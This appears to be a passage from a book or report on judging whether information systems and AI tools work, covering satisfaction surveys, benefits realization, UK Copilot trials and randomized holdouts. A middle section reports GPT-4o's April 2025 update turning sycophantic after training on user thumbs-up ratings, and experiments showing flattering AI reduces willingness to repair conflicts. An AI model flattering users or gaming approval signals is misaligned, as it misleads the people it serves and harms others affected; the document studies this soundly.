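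The correlation of 0.44 probably overstates the link, because the same managers judged both the system and their unit's performance. If the two were unrelated but managers' general mood accounted for 40% of the variation in each answer, mood alone would produce a correlation of 0.4. Gelderman acknowledged this problem and a second one, which is that organizations that build good information systems tend to be good at other things too. His study was still more careful than several earlier ones, which asked users whether the system contributed to their performance and reported that satisfied users said it did.

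The same weakness affects tests of whole models. *Assessing the Validity of IS Success Models* compared DeLone and McLean's model with Seddon's, using questionnaires from 274 users of a student information system at an American university. Both models fitted the data reasonably well. But the data were users' own reports of quality, usefulness, satisfaction and use, with no measure of whether the university ran any better, so the fit shows only that users' answers were consistent with one another.

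The link is weaker when researchers measure performance themselves. Hornbæk and Law's 2007 paper, *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, combined raw data from 73 studies. The correlation between satisfaction and effectiveness, measured for example by counting errors, was only 0.16, so one accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The correlation between satisfaction and speed was only slightly higher, at 0.20. These are usability studies, and someone who has used a system for a year may judge it more accurately than someone who has just tried it.

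*User evaluations of IS as surrogates for objective performance* (Goodhue and colleagues, 2000) reports a controlled experiment on systems that people have to use. Users' ratings of how well the system suited the task were related to one objective measure of performance but not to a second. Yuthas and colleagues ran a laboratory study in which people managed an inventory with the help of an accounting system. Both satisfaction and use were closely related to the quality of their decisions, though not closely enough to replace it as a measure. Satisfaction can therefore be informative, but its link to performance varies a great deal from one setting to another, so an organization cannot assume that the link is strong for its own system.

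### An argument from satisfied users

People who cite good ratings as proof that a system works seldom spell out their reasoning. It needs something like these premises:

1. Users can see whether the system brings about the intended result.
2. They judge it by the organization's goal.
3. The people who answer are representative of everyone the system affects.

Together these would make high satisfaction strong evidence. In practice, each of them often fails.

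Users may not be able to tell whether a tool is helping them, even when they see their own work every day. Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991), in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, gave people a simulated production-scheduling task and a what-if tool for testing the effects of a decision before making it. The tool improved performance for about half of them and worsened it for the rest. All but one believed that it had helped, and the mistaken beliefs persisted despite feedback showing that people had done worse with it. A satisfaction survey would have found near-unanimous approval of a tool that harmed about half its users. Programmers have been similarly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

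Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to performance. *The Effects of Information System User Expectations on Their Performance and Perceptions* (Szajna and Scamell, 1993) describes an experiment in which people began with unrealistically high, realistic or unrealistically low expectations of a system. Their expectations were associated with how satisfied they were but not with how well they made decisions. If the same is true at work, a vendor's enthusiastic training day could change the ratings in the first survey without changing performance.

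The premise that users judge a system by the organization's goal is doubtful because satisfaction, as Seddon defines it, is an evaluation on a scale from pleasant to unpleasant. Sometimes what pleases the user is also what the organization wants. For example, a doctor who dictates notes and the hospital both want an accurate transcript. But an insurer's investigators might prefer a model that flags claims they can close in two minutes, and a salesperson might like software that produces optimistic forecasts. These users can honestly report that they are satisfied, because answering a satisfaction survey doesn't require them to consider what the company is paying for.

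Ratings can mislead when the customers who give them differ from those who don't. Suppose the broadband company asks for a thumbs up or down at the end of each conversation that the assistant handles alone. Of the customers whose connection works again, 20% give a rating, and 90% of those ratings are positive. Most customers who give up just close the window. Only 2% of them give a rating, and 10% of those ratings are positive.

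| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations without an agent | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Connections repaired | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Ratings received | 1,020 | 770 |
| Positive ratings | 902 | 637 |
| Share positive | 88% | 83% |
| Share positive if everyone had answered | 77% | 50% |

The share of these conversations that end in a repair falls from 83% to 50%, but the approval rating falls by only about six percentage points. The response rate drops from 17% to 11%, so the number of ratings is more revealing than the ratings are. A company could also phone a random sample of customers who gave no rating.

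A satisfaction survey covers only users, even if all of them respond, and the people a system affects most are often not its users. Patients do not rate a sepsis alert, for example, and job applicants do not rate the software that ranks them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes flattery as well as answers that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

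Companies refine such a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It now believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

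Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of questions, known as offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. So did the results of A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had specifically asked them to look for, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time.

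OpenAI had to choose between its metrics and its testers' impressions, and it launched the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward signal because they too relied partly on users' immediate reactions. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts those ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law in which the measure and the check on it shared an error.

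OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. The company did have several measures of user approval.

After two days of watching early usage and feedback, OpenAI could see by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that immediate thumbs-up signals had looked positive but led to dissatisfaction over time.

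This failure was short and fairly easy to notice, perhaps partly because people judged a single flattering answer differently from a weekend of them and could compare their experiences in public. A smaller shift in the same direction might have lasted much longer, because it too would have looked acceptable on the metrics used to approve this one.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch. It would do so on the basis of rough measures or testers' judgment even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would:

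- add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to let testers' judgment override good numbers is the most important of these, and probably the hardest to keep. Testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI did not report how often this had happened with earlier updates. Without that record, a manager under pressure to launch can dismiss the next warning as a false alarm.

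### What flattering answers do to people

The GPT-4o case shows that a company can train a model for user approval and regret it. It doesn't show whether users were worse off. Controlled experiments can test this by giving some people a sycophantic model and others a model more willing to disagree.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) describes experiments in which participants received advice about a conflict with another person. In one experiment, the conflict was a real one from their own lives. Participants who used the sycophantic model rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict.

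To explain these effects, Cheng and colleagues examined the answers and found that the sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. They suggest that the model may have narrowed people's attention to their own side of the story, though this analysis was exploratory. They also found the effects across a broad population, so the problem does not seem limited to people who are vulnerable or know little about technology.

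In DeLone and McLean's terms, satisfaction and the intention to use the system rose while at least one benefit fell. A company that used its ratings and a measure of customer loyalty to check each other would have seen both improve. The other party to the conflict was the person most likely to notice the harm, but never used the model and so would not appear in any survey of its users.

The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they later did. Not every conflict needs repair, since the user is sometimes in the right, but a model that agrees with everyone cannot help people find out whether they are right. For an organization meant to give good advice, the result is a reason to distrust ratings of advice in particular, because people seek advice when they do not already know what is right.

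### When users' reactions are worth acting on

Users' approval proves little, but users are still worth listening to because they have often noticed problems before those problems showed up in metrics. User reports helped Anthropic find the bugs in Claude, and nurses at Michigan objected to the number of sepsis alerts during COVID-19. A weekend of ordinary use exposed a problem in GPT-4o that OpenAI's tests had missed.

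Approval and disapproval are not equally informative. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems have quietly failed, and that 64 of the 80 working systems and 12 of the 20 failed ones get high ratings.

| | High ratings | Low ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Failed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Share that has failed | 16% | 33% | 20% |

In an invented example, a manager with no other evidence starts with a 20% estimate of the chance that a system is failing. High ratings lower the estimate to 16%, which is hardly worth the cost of the survey, while low ratings raise it to 33%, enough to justify a closer look. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.19 between ratings and results, slightly higher than the 0.16 that Hornbæk and Law found for effectiveness. Low ratings change the estimate more because most systems in the example work and most get good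 ratings, so bad ratings are less common.

Still, two thirds of the systems with low ratings in this example work. *Help that is not recognized* (2012) reports two studies of decision-making software in which users' evaluations diverged seriously from their actual performance, and cites earlier evidence that the relation can even be negative. As a result, people may neglect a tool that would help them. A hospital that switched off an alert simply because doctors disliked it could make this mistake, so low ratings are a reason to measure results before removing a system.

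Specific complaints and workarounds are more useful than an overall rating. Specific complaints help because someone can check them. "The instructions mention a button my router doesn't have" would have led the broadband company to the cause of its problem in an afternoon, whereas a thumbs-down would not. Workarounds are informative because they take effort. The Beta sales department's return to its spreadsheets showed more clearly than any survey that the new system did not suit its work.

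A fall in voluntary use deserves attention if the need for the system hasn't changed and no better alternative has appeared. The broadband company could measure voluntary use by offering every customer a choice between the assistant and a human agent. If the share of previous users who chose the assistant fell from 60% to 30%, the company would have good reason to test whether the assistant still repaired connections. A steady share would be only weak evidence that it did, since the experiments on sycophancy suggest that people may willingly return to a system that does them no good.

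Satisfaction is most trustworthy when users soon learn how things went, want the same result as the organization, and have not had their ratings used to train the system. Organizations can create some of these conditions. Goodhue and colleagues suggest that users' evaluations may follow performance more closely when users get feedback on their own performance, although the what-if experiment shows that feedback does not always correct a mistaken belief. It also helps to wait before asking and to ask for a fact. A customer asked "Were you satisfied with this conversation?" may rate the assistant's manners, but almost anyone can answer "Has your connection worked since then?" a week later.

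## Benefits: stating them, assigning them and checking them later

A company can easily ask its customers a week later whether their connection works, but only if someone has decided that this is what matters and has the job of asking. *Benefits realization* is the management practice of naming the benefits an organization expects from a system, giving each one an owner and a measure, and checking later whether it has been achieved. It divides what DeLone and McLean call net benefits into items small enough for one manager to be responsible for.

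Well over a hundred organizations have used a version developed at Cranfield School of Management in England. *Managing the Realization of Business Benefits from IT Investments* (Peppard, Ward and Daniel, 2007) introduces it with the case of a bank that spent $10 million on software for managing its dealings with customers. The bank expected to keep more customers, sell more products to each of them, turn more leads into sales and run cheaper marketing campaigns. The project team delivered the system on time, within budget and to specification, but three years later few of the benefits had appeared.

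The bank knew what it wanted from the system, but it had not worked out which employees would have to work differently to get it. For example, a list of promising customers doesn't lead to sales until someone has time to call them. The bank had concentrated on installing the technology as fast as possible, and it had succeeded by the usual project measures.

### Five principles and seven questions

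Peppard and colleagues base their method on five principles:

- Technology has no value in itself, and until people use it well it only costs money.
- Benefits arise when technology lets people do things differently.
- Only managers and users can make those changes, so IT staff cannot be accountable for the benefits.
- Every project has outcomes, but some of them are harmful.
- Benefits need active management, because they do not follow automatically and often arrive long after the system does.

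Making managers accountable is probably the most useful of these ideas. At the broadband company, engineers can keep the chat assistant running, but only the head of support can decide what agents do with the time it frees. The idea that people must work differently applies less well to AI. If a customer repairs their connection by following the assistant's instructions, they benefit even if no employee works differently. But the company still needs a manager to turn the shorter queue for agents into lower costs or better service.

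Before an organization commits any money, its managers and IT staff answer seven questions together:

1. Why must we improve?
2. What improvements are necessary or possible, and do the main stakeholders agree on them?
3. What will each stakeholder gain, and how will we measure it?
4. Who owns each benefit?
5. What changes does each benefit require?
6. Who will make sure that each change happens?
7. How and when can people make these changes?

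The bank could have answered most of the first three questions, since it had a detailed list of expected benefits. It had no good answer to the question about changes, so it could not have put anybody in charge of them.

### The benefits dependency network

The answers go into a diagram called a *benefits dependency network*. The objectives of the investment are on the right, next to the benefits that would achieve them. Changes in how people work are further left, and the IT capabilities that make those changes possible are on the far left. Lines connect each item to whatever depends on it. The diagram separates permanent changes, such as spending more sales time on new customers, from one-off preparations, such as training staff or redefining their roles.

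A team normally builds the network from right to left, starting with a need instead of a product. One European paper manufacturer spent about 20 million euros a year on some 50 marketing campaigns, and its sales and marketing staff blamed each other for the poor results. Working backwards from the goal, managers found that most campaigns ran late, that staff did not consistently follow up on replies, and that nobody measured wasted mailings. Better planning and some simple software solved part of the problem. For the part that needed a new system, the company ran a four-month pilot and compared it with the same campaign run the old way in another country. Sales were at least 20% higher in the pilot, even after the company allowed for the staff's extra enthusiasm.

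Sometimes the exercise shows that an organization does not need new software. A British health trust was considering a system to coordinate beds across its five hospitals. While building the network, it found that all five already used the same system but followed different procedures. It made the procedures consistent, gained 15% more capacity and spent the money on medical equipment instead.

With a new technology, an organization may not know in advance what benefits are possible. Peppard and colleagues then recommend working from left to right, starting with what the technology can do. They add that a pilot should test technical feasibility and also confirm how large the benefits are and what changes in work they need. Many organizations buy AI this way, because a tool looks promising, so they have to use their pilots to find out what a more conventional project would have settled at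 the start.

### A network for an AI document assistant

Suppose a city's permit office with 40 caseworkers buys an AI assistant to draft letters and summarize meetings. The office receives and decides 200 applications a week, and another 2,000 are waiting. The waiting time is roughly the number of applications waiting divided by the number decided each week, or 2,000 / 200 = 10 weeks. The office wants to shorten this wait.

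The wait will shrink only if the office decides more applications than it receives. Each decision takes about five hours of concentrated work, which a caseworker cannot do in the gaps between phone calls. The assistant saves each caseworker 30 minutes a day, but only a few minutes at a time. Team leaders therefore have to move letters and calls out of one morning a week so that every caseworker gets an uninterrupted block of two and a half hours. Forty such blocks a week make 100 hours, enough for 20 more decisions. After 50 weeks, 1,000 applications would be waiting, and the wait would be about four and a half weeks.

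| Link and measure | Owner | First review | Before | Plan for one year | Result after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per caseworker per day, from a timed sample | Office manager | 1 month | – | 30 | 30 |
| Usable blocks of time kept free each week | Senior team leader | 2 months | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| Work reassigned, in decisions per week | Head of casework | 4 months | 200 | 220 | 202 |
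| Wait for the public, in weeks | Director | 12 months | 10 | 4.5 | 9.4 |

In the last column, the team leaders could not find anyone to cover the phones, so only four caseworkers got their free morning. The other 36 each still save half an hour a day, but they spend it on longer breaks and more carefully worded emails. The office could truthfully report that the assistant saves 5,000 hours a year, worth £125,000 at £25 an hour. But only 500 of those hours go into decisions, and the public waits almost as long as before.

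By counting free mornings, the director can discover the problem after two months and see who can fix it. If she looked only at the wait, she would discover it after a year and might well blame the software. The timed sample is still worth having, because rearranging the week would have achieved nothing if no minutes had been saved.

Caseworkers may also feel less rushed. This benefit belongs in a separate branch of the network, with its own owner and a measure such as resignations or sick leave. If the office leaves it out of the plan, managers can bring it up afterwards to excuse the missing decisions.

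### What surveys of practice have found

Few organizations have worked this way. *Evaluation and realisation of IS/IT benefits* (Ward, Taylor and Bond, 1996) reports on a 1994 survey of British practice, in which very few of the 60 organizations that replied had a comprehensive process for managing benefits. Peppard and colleagues, who describe the survey as one of the 200 largest UK companies, report that 47% admitted to overstating benefits to get investments approved, which would be about 28 of the 60. The true share may have been higher, since overstating benefits is awkward to admit.

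In *Improving the Impact of IT Development Projects*, Ashurst, Doherty and Peppard examined the records of 25 projects at a large global consultancy and received detailed answers from 15 of the project managers. Most projects had a list of benefits, written mainly to get the project approved, but these tended to be vague ("to reduce time to market") or to describe features of the software. None of the projects had named an owner for any benefit, written a plan for realizing it, or set aside time or money for changing how people worked.

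The researchers chose projects that the consultancy judged successful. This makes the absence of owners and plans more striking, but it also complicates the case for the method. The projects may have delivered their benefits without it, which would make it less necessary than it seems. Or "successful" may have meant that the software arrived on time and worked, as it did at the bank. Because the sample included no unsuccessful projects, it cannot show whether owners and plans make a difference.

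Two later surveys come closer to answering that. Ward, De Hertogh and Viaene (2007), in *Managing Benefits from IS/IT Investments*, repeated the British study and extended it to Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. More organizations now used formal methods, but most still had ample room for improvement. Those that were better at delivering benefits were more likely to manage them comprehensively. Ward, Daniel and Peppard (2008), in *Building Better Business Cases for IT Investments*, surveyed over 100 European organizations. Those whose business cases followed the paper's suggested approach got more value from their investments.

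These are associations, and good management in general could produce them. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 40 are well run. Investments succeed at 70% of the well-run companies and 30% of the others, whether or not they manage benefits. If 30 of the well-run companies and 10 of the others manage benefits, the success rate will be 60% among companies that do and 37% among those that don't, even though the practice has no effect. John Ward, who helped develop the method, also co-wrote all three surveys. The method may still work, and it is hard to see how an organization could check a benefit that it never wrote down. But the case for naming and measuring benefits to notice failure rests mostly on common sense, and the evidence that doing so prevents failure is weaker than its advocates suggest.

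### Why an inflated promise discourages later checks

Peppard and colleagues describe the appraisal of new investments as a ritual people have to get through before a project can begin. They think this is why so few companies review their systems afterwards, since everyone involved already knows that many of the promised benefits are unlikely to appear.

For example, a system costs £1.0 million a year, and its sponsor expects it to bring in £1.2 million. The board rarely approves anything that returns less than £1.5 million, so the sponsor writes down £2.0 million. The system then brings in £1.2 million, as expected. It is worth keeping, but a review would show a shortfall of 40%. The sponsor has a strong reason to avoid the review, and so does the finance director who approved the figure.

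The inflated forecast does more damage later, because it leaves no credible baseline for detecting a quiet failure. Suppose that after three years the return drops to £0.7 million, less than the system costs. Nobody measured the earlier £1.2 million, so the only figure on file is the £2.0 million forecast, which people stopped believing long ago. An analyst who now finds £0.7 million can't tell whether the system has deteriorated or was always this poor. If someone points out that the return is far below the forecast, colleagues can correctly reply that returns always are.

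One way to discourage managers from exaggerating benefits is to hold them to their forecasts. At a major British bank, managers must personally sign for each benefit in the business case, and the bank then includes it in their future targets. This gives a manager a good reason to promise £1.2 million rather than £2.0 million. It also gives the manager a reason to report later that the money arrived, so somebody else should measure the benefit.

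### Minutes saved in the British civil service

In autumn 2024, the British government tried out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 employees of 12 organizations over three months. Its main result was that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. 82% of users also said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

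The 26 minutes came from a survey near the end of the trial. Each participant chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. Of the 20,000 people with a licence, 7,115 responded. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders in the usage data were inactive in a typical 30-day period. The survey therefore probably overrepresents people who liked Copilot. If those who did not respond saved no time, the average falls to about 9 minutes.

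The Government Digital Service itself cautioned readers to consider other research on the value of such self-reported savings, but public statements about the experiment tended to omit this caution. A minister told Parliament that the experiment had used a "robust methodology", according to UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), and Microsoft described the saving as "a significant productivity boost" when scaled across the public workforce.

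The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organizations, looked more closely at its own staff. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) analyzes one-week diaries from 300 of the department's roughly 1,000 licence holders, who recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without. If someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the department sensibly counted the time spent as a loss. The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and had another analyst grade the results without knowing who had used it.

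| Task | Minutes saved, from diaries | After correction | Difference with Copilot when observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing research or reports | 96 | 48 | 29 minutes faster, better work |
| Analyzing data | 120 | 36 | 4 minutes slower, worse work |
| Making presentations | 48 | 0 | 8 minutes faster, worse work |
| Writing an email | 12 | 12 | 13 seconds faster, better work |

With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of the last column. The correction to the diaries is more informative, because it removed more than two thirds of the apparent saving on data analysis and all of it on presentations. If a survey's only question is "How much time did you save?", people have to make this correction in their heads.

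In the department's pilot, 72% of respondents were satisfied with Copilot, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Six colleagues without a licence had not noticed any improvement either. This is weak evidence against Copilot, because measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. The findings show more about the limits of the evaluation, which measured early effects, such as time saved, but had only anecdotes about what followed. Some staff said they used the time for policy work, others for training or a lunchtime walk.

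A third trial improved on the survey method but measured the same link. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares the answers of 1,716 users with those of 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. After adjusting for differences in jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI, the analysts estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The figures were still self-reported, nobody had recorded a baseline, and licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues rather than at random.

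The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, published its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* in May 2026. The guide explains that saving a few minutes on many tasks rarely frees a meaningful block of time, and that speeding up one step may not speed up the whole process if the work then waits for an approval. The auditors found that the large financial savings promised from AI had not yet materialized in government or business. They advise audit committees to ask how the organization will measure a pilot's success and use the evidence to decide whether to stop, expand or redesign it.

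The auditors also argue that organizations should not judge experiments by the same value-for-money test as established technology. That is reasonable for a pilot, where the purpose is to learn, but not for a tool in general use. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a pilot with 30,000 (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools*). If each person saved 26 minutes a day, the total would be almost 220,000 hours a day. Patients will be seen sooner only if managers use some of those hours for appointments.

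Time savings are easier to use when they come in one block. The Ministry of Justice quotes a probation officer who tried Justice Transcribe, an AI tool that writes up conversations with offenders. After a day with ten appointments, the officer left at 8pm with all the notes done, and could start the next day on other work instead of spending the whole morning catching up. The ministry has since given the tool to every probation officer in England and Wales.

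The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) counts over 1.2 million meetings summarized in under ten months, which measures use. *Lammy* (Dunton, 2026) reports the justice secretary's claim that AI was on course to save his ministry tens of thousands of staff days a year. To learn whether the tool serves its purpose of protecting the public and rehabilitating offenders, the ministry would also need to know how officers spend the days saved and whether the people they supervise commit fewer crimes.

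### Benefits that arrive and later fade

Peppard and colleagues want managers to keep working on a project after the technology is installed, and to stop only once each promised benefit has arrived or clearly never will. This rule would have helped the bank, whose benefits never arrived. But quiet failure often begins after a system has delivered what it promised, when a manager who follows the rule has already stopped. This gap mattered less in 2007, when software mostly stayed the same until someone upgraded it, but an AI assistant can change whenever its vendor alters the model.

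Suppose the permit office's plan works. After a year, the office decides 220 applications a week, the wait is down to four and a half weeks, and the director signs off the benefits. In the second year, a new head of casework fills the free mornings with meetings. Decisions fall back to 200 a week, the same as the number of new applications, so the queue stays at 1,000 and the wait settles at five weeks. That is still half what it was before the office had the assistant, so the director sees no reason to worry. But the office is now paying for an assistant that no longer helps shorten the wait. The wait remains shorter only because caseworkers cleared half the queue in the first year. Someone would have to keep counting weekly decisions and free mornings to notice the change.

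Ashurst and colleagues partly fill this gap. They add "benefits exploitation", which continues for as long as a system is in operation, and they think that in practice review should be continuous too. But exploitation is mainly a search for further benefits as users gain experience, and a team looking for new benefits may not notice that it is losing existing ones. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, an October 2026 case study of Justice Transcribe, includes a step called "Realise and sustain benefits", followed by one for making the improvements part of normal operations. Sustaining benefits is the right aim, but once a tool is part of normal operations, people may stop thinking it needs checking.

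Budgets can have the same effect. In *Three CIO Advisory Board Responses* (DellaVecchia, Scantlebury and Stevenson, 2008), John Stevenson objects to the principle that technology has no inherent value. He would divide spending into projects, whose value a company should track, and required spending, which he thinks has inherent value. This is sensible for something like email, which a company could hardly operate without. But an AI assistant may begin as a project and later become a standard part of everyone's office software. It then counts as required spending, and nobody tracks its value.

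The simplest fix is to review each link regularly instead of once, and to assign the review to a post so that it doesn't lapse when the owner leaves. The permit office could count decisions every month and free mornings every quarter, since both figures are easy to collect, and repeat the timed sample once a year and after any major change to the assistant. Results also need to arrive while they are still useful. The Department for Business and Trade tested another AI tool, Redbox, until March 2025 and published its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), eighteen months later.

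Recurring reviews can also make a useful system look like a failing one. The National Audit Office warns that AI used outside an organization may increase the organization's workload, for example by making applications easier to write. If the permit office receives 240 applications a week in the second year and still decides 220, its queue grows back to 2,000 and the wait to about nine weeks. The director might conclude that the assistant has stopped helping, but without it the office would have decided only 200 a week and the wait would be 15 weeks.

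## Comparing results with and without the system

Nobody can observe the permit office's 15-week wait, because it is the wait the office would have had without its assistant. Judging whether a system is still helping always means estimating this kind of figure, which researchers call a *counterfactual*. Last year's results are much easier to find, but they don't show what this year's results would have been without the system.

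Imagine an online retailer with 10,000 customer contacts a week. Before it bought a chat assistant, its human agents solved 65% of customers' problems. Over the next year it also simplified its returns policy, so agents on their own would now solve 70%. Only 65% of the contacts that start with the assistant end in a solution, so about 500 customers a week go without one because of the assistant. If the retailer compared this year's rate only with last year's, it would miss this loss and might conclude that the assistant does as well as the agents for less money.

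*Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) lists other reasons why before-and-after figures mislead, including general trends and other changes made at the same time. One of the less obvious reasons is regression to the mean. Organizations often buy a system after an unusually bad period, and results tend to improve after such a period anyway. An analyst can correct for the changes she knows about, but she needs a comparison group from the same weeks to account for the rest.

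### A permanent random holdout

The most direct way to get a comparison group is a *holdout*, a small random share of cases from which the organization withholds the system for as long as it is in use. The retailer could set one up in four steps:

1. Before any contact, software assigns 5% of customers to the holdout at random, so that staff cannot choose who is in it.
2. Held-out customers go straight to a human agent, while everyone else starts with the assistant.
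3. A week later, the company asks both groups the same question: is your problem solved?
4. An analyst compares everyone assigned to each group, whatever happened afterwards. A customer who gives up on the assistant and finds an agent still counts in the assistant's group. Otherwise the hardest cases would drop out of its results.

The comparison assumes that the treatment of one group does not affect the other, which may be false if both groups depend on the same human agents. When the assistant handles many contacts well, agents have shorter queues, so held-out customers also get better help and the comparison understates the assistant's benefit. If the retailer lays off so many agents that the rest are overworked, held-out customers get worse help and the comparison overstates the benefit.

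A holdout also gives some customers worse service. If the assistant solves 75% of problems and the agents 70%, about 25 of the 500 held-out customers each week miss a solution they would otherwise have had. That is acceptable when the loss is small and the customer can call again, but not when the system is a proven safeguard against serious harm. Choosing a new holdout group every six months keeps the same customers from always being worse off, and six months is still long enough to see whether more customers leave in one group than in the other.

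### How long a holdout takes to find a problem

Suppose agents alone solve 70% of problems and the share with the assistant has fallen to 65%. The retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. The number of held-out contacts it needs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) × (1 + 1/19) / d²

Here d is the gap, 0.05, and p is the midpoint of the two rates, 0.675. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The fraction 1/19 appears because 19 customers use the assistant for each one held out. The result is about 725 held-out contacts, which takes about a week and a half at 500 a week.

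| Gap to detect | Held-out contacts needed | Time with a 5% holdout | Time with a 20% holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points (70% and 65%) | 725 | 1.5 weeks | 3 days |
| 2 points (70% and 68%) | 4,400 | 9 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 1 point (70% and 69%) | 17,500 | 35 weeks | 10 weeks |

The second column is for the 5% holdout. The formula squares the gap, so detecting a gap one fifth the size takes about 25 times as many contacts. These times assume that the retailer learns the outcome of every contact. If only a fifth of customers answer the follow-up question, detecting a one-point gap takes more than three years.

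Holdouts are good at catching sudden failures, but a gradual one can do months of damage before it is detected. Suppose the assistant starts level with the agents and then loses a tenth of a point every week. A test of all the data since the decline began reaches 80% power only after about 24 weeks. By then the gap is 2.4 points, and about 2,700 more customers have gone without a solution. Using only the latest four weeks would give a more current figure, but with a margin of error of two points either way. A 20% holdout would shorten the 24 weeks to 16.

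The retailer can detect the fall sooner if it knows which contacts are likely to be affected. If the whole one-point fall comes from a tenth of contacts, such as those about a new product line, the gap among those contacts is ten points. Detecting it takes about 190 held-out contacts of that kind, or less than four weeks instead of 35. But the analyst has to choose the group in advance, because if she searches 20 groups for a gap, she should expect about one false alarm.

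### Looking at the results every week

A manager with a holdout will want to check it every week, but an ordinary significance test keeps its 5% risk of a false alarm only if she looks once. If she tests the accumulated data weekly for a year and acts on the first significant result, the risk rises to about 32%, because random variation could produce a significant result at each test. A false alarm could lead her to scrap a good assistant.

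A *sequential test* keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. If she plans five looks, she can act only when the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference) is below 1.6% instead of 5%. The longest possible test takes about a quarter more data than a test with a single look, but it will usually end early if the gap is large.

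A permanent holdout has no last look, so it needs a method that works for any number of looks. In a simple version, the manager calculates how probable the results so far would be if the assistant were five points worse than the agents, and divides this by how probable they would be if there were no difference. If there really is no difference, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often she looks. She should restart the calculation from time to time, since a good first year would otherwise outweigh the evidence of a recent decline. Each restart adds a new risk of a false alarm, of up to 5%.

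### Repeated randomized tests at NYU Langone

NYU Langone Health, the New York hospital system where Horwitz and her colleagues work, began running randomized tests routinely in January 2018. It was spending more than a million dollars on alerts, reminder letters, community health workers and about 19,000 phone calls to patients who had just gone home, but had little idea whether any of it worked. The team completed ten tests in the first year, and its staff cost less than $350,000 a year.

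For the phone calls, the team worked with a hospital that had too few staff to call everyone. The team removed patients with even medical-record numbers from the call list and compared them with the odd-numbered patients. Among 3,267 patients, the calls did not change hospital and emergency visits within 30 days or patients' ratings of their care. Letters about overdue preventive care had no effect either, and stopping them would save $25,000 a year.

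NYU Langone now states on its website that its calls did nothing to reduce readmissions, but the trial was too small to establish that. If about 15% of patients are normally readmitted within 30 days, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 3.5 percentage points. It could easily have missed a drop of one point, which might be enough to justify the calls.

The team's first test, of a redesigned flu vaccination alert, was flawed because the software randomized patients. Nurses look after many patients, so nearly every nurse saw both versions. For the next alert, the team randomized whole medical practices. The flu test did reveal that the alert was going off in operating rooms. According to *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials*, fixing this and removing the dismissal button cut alerts from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, without reducing vaccination orders.

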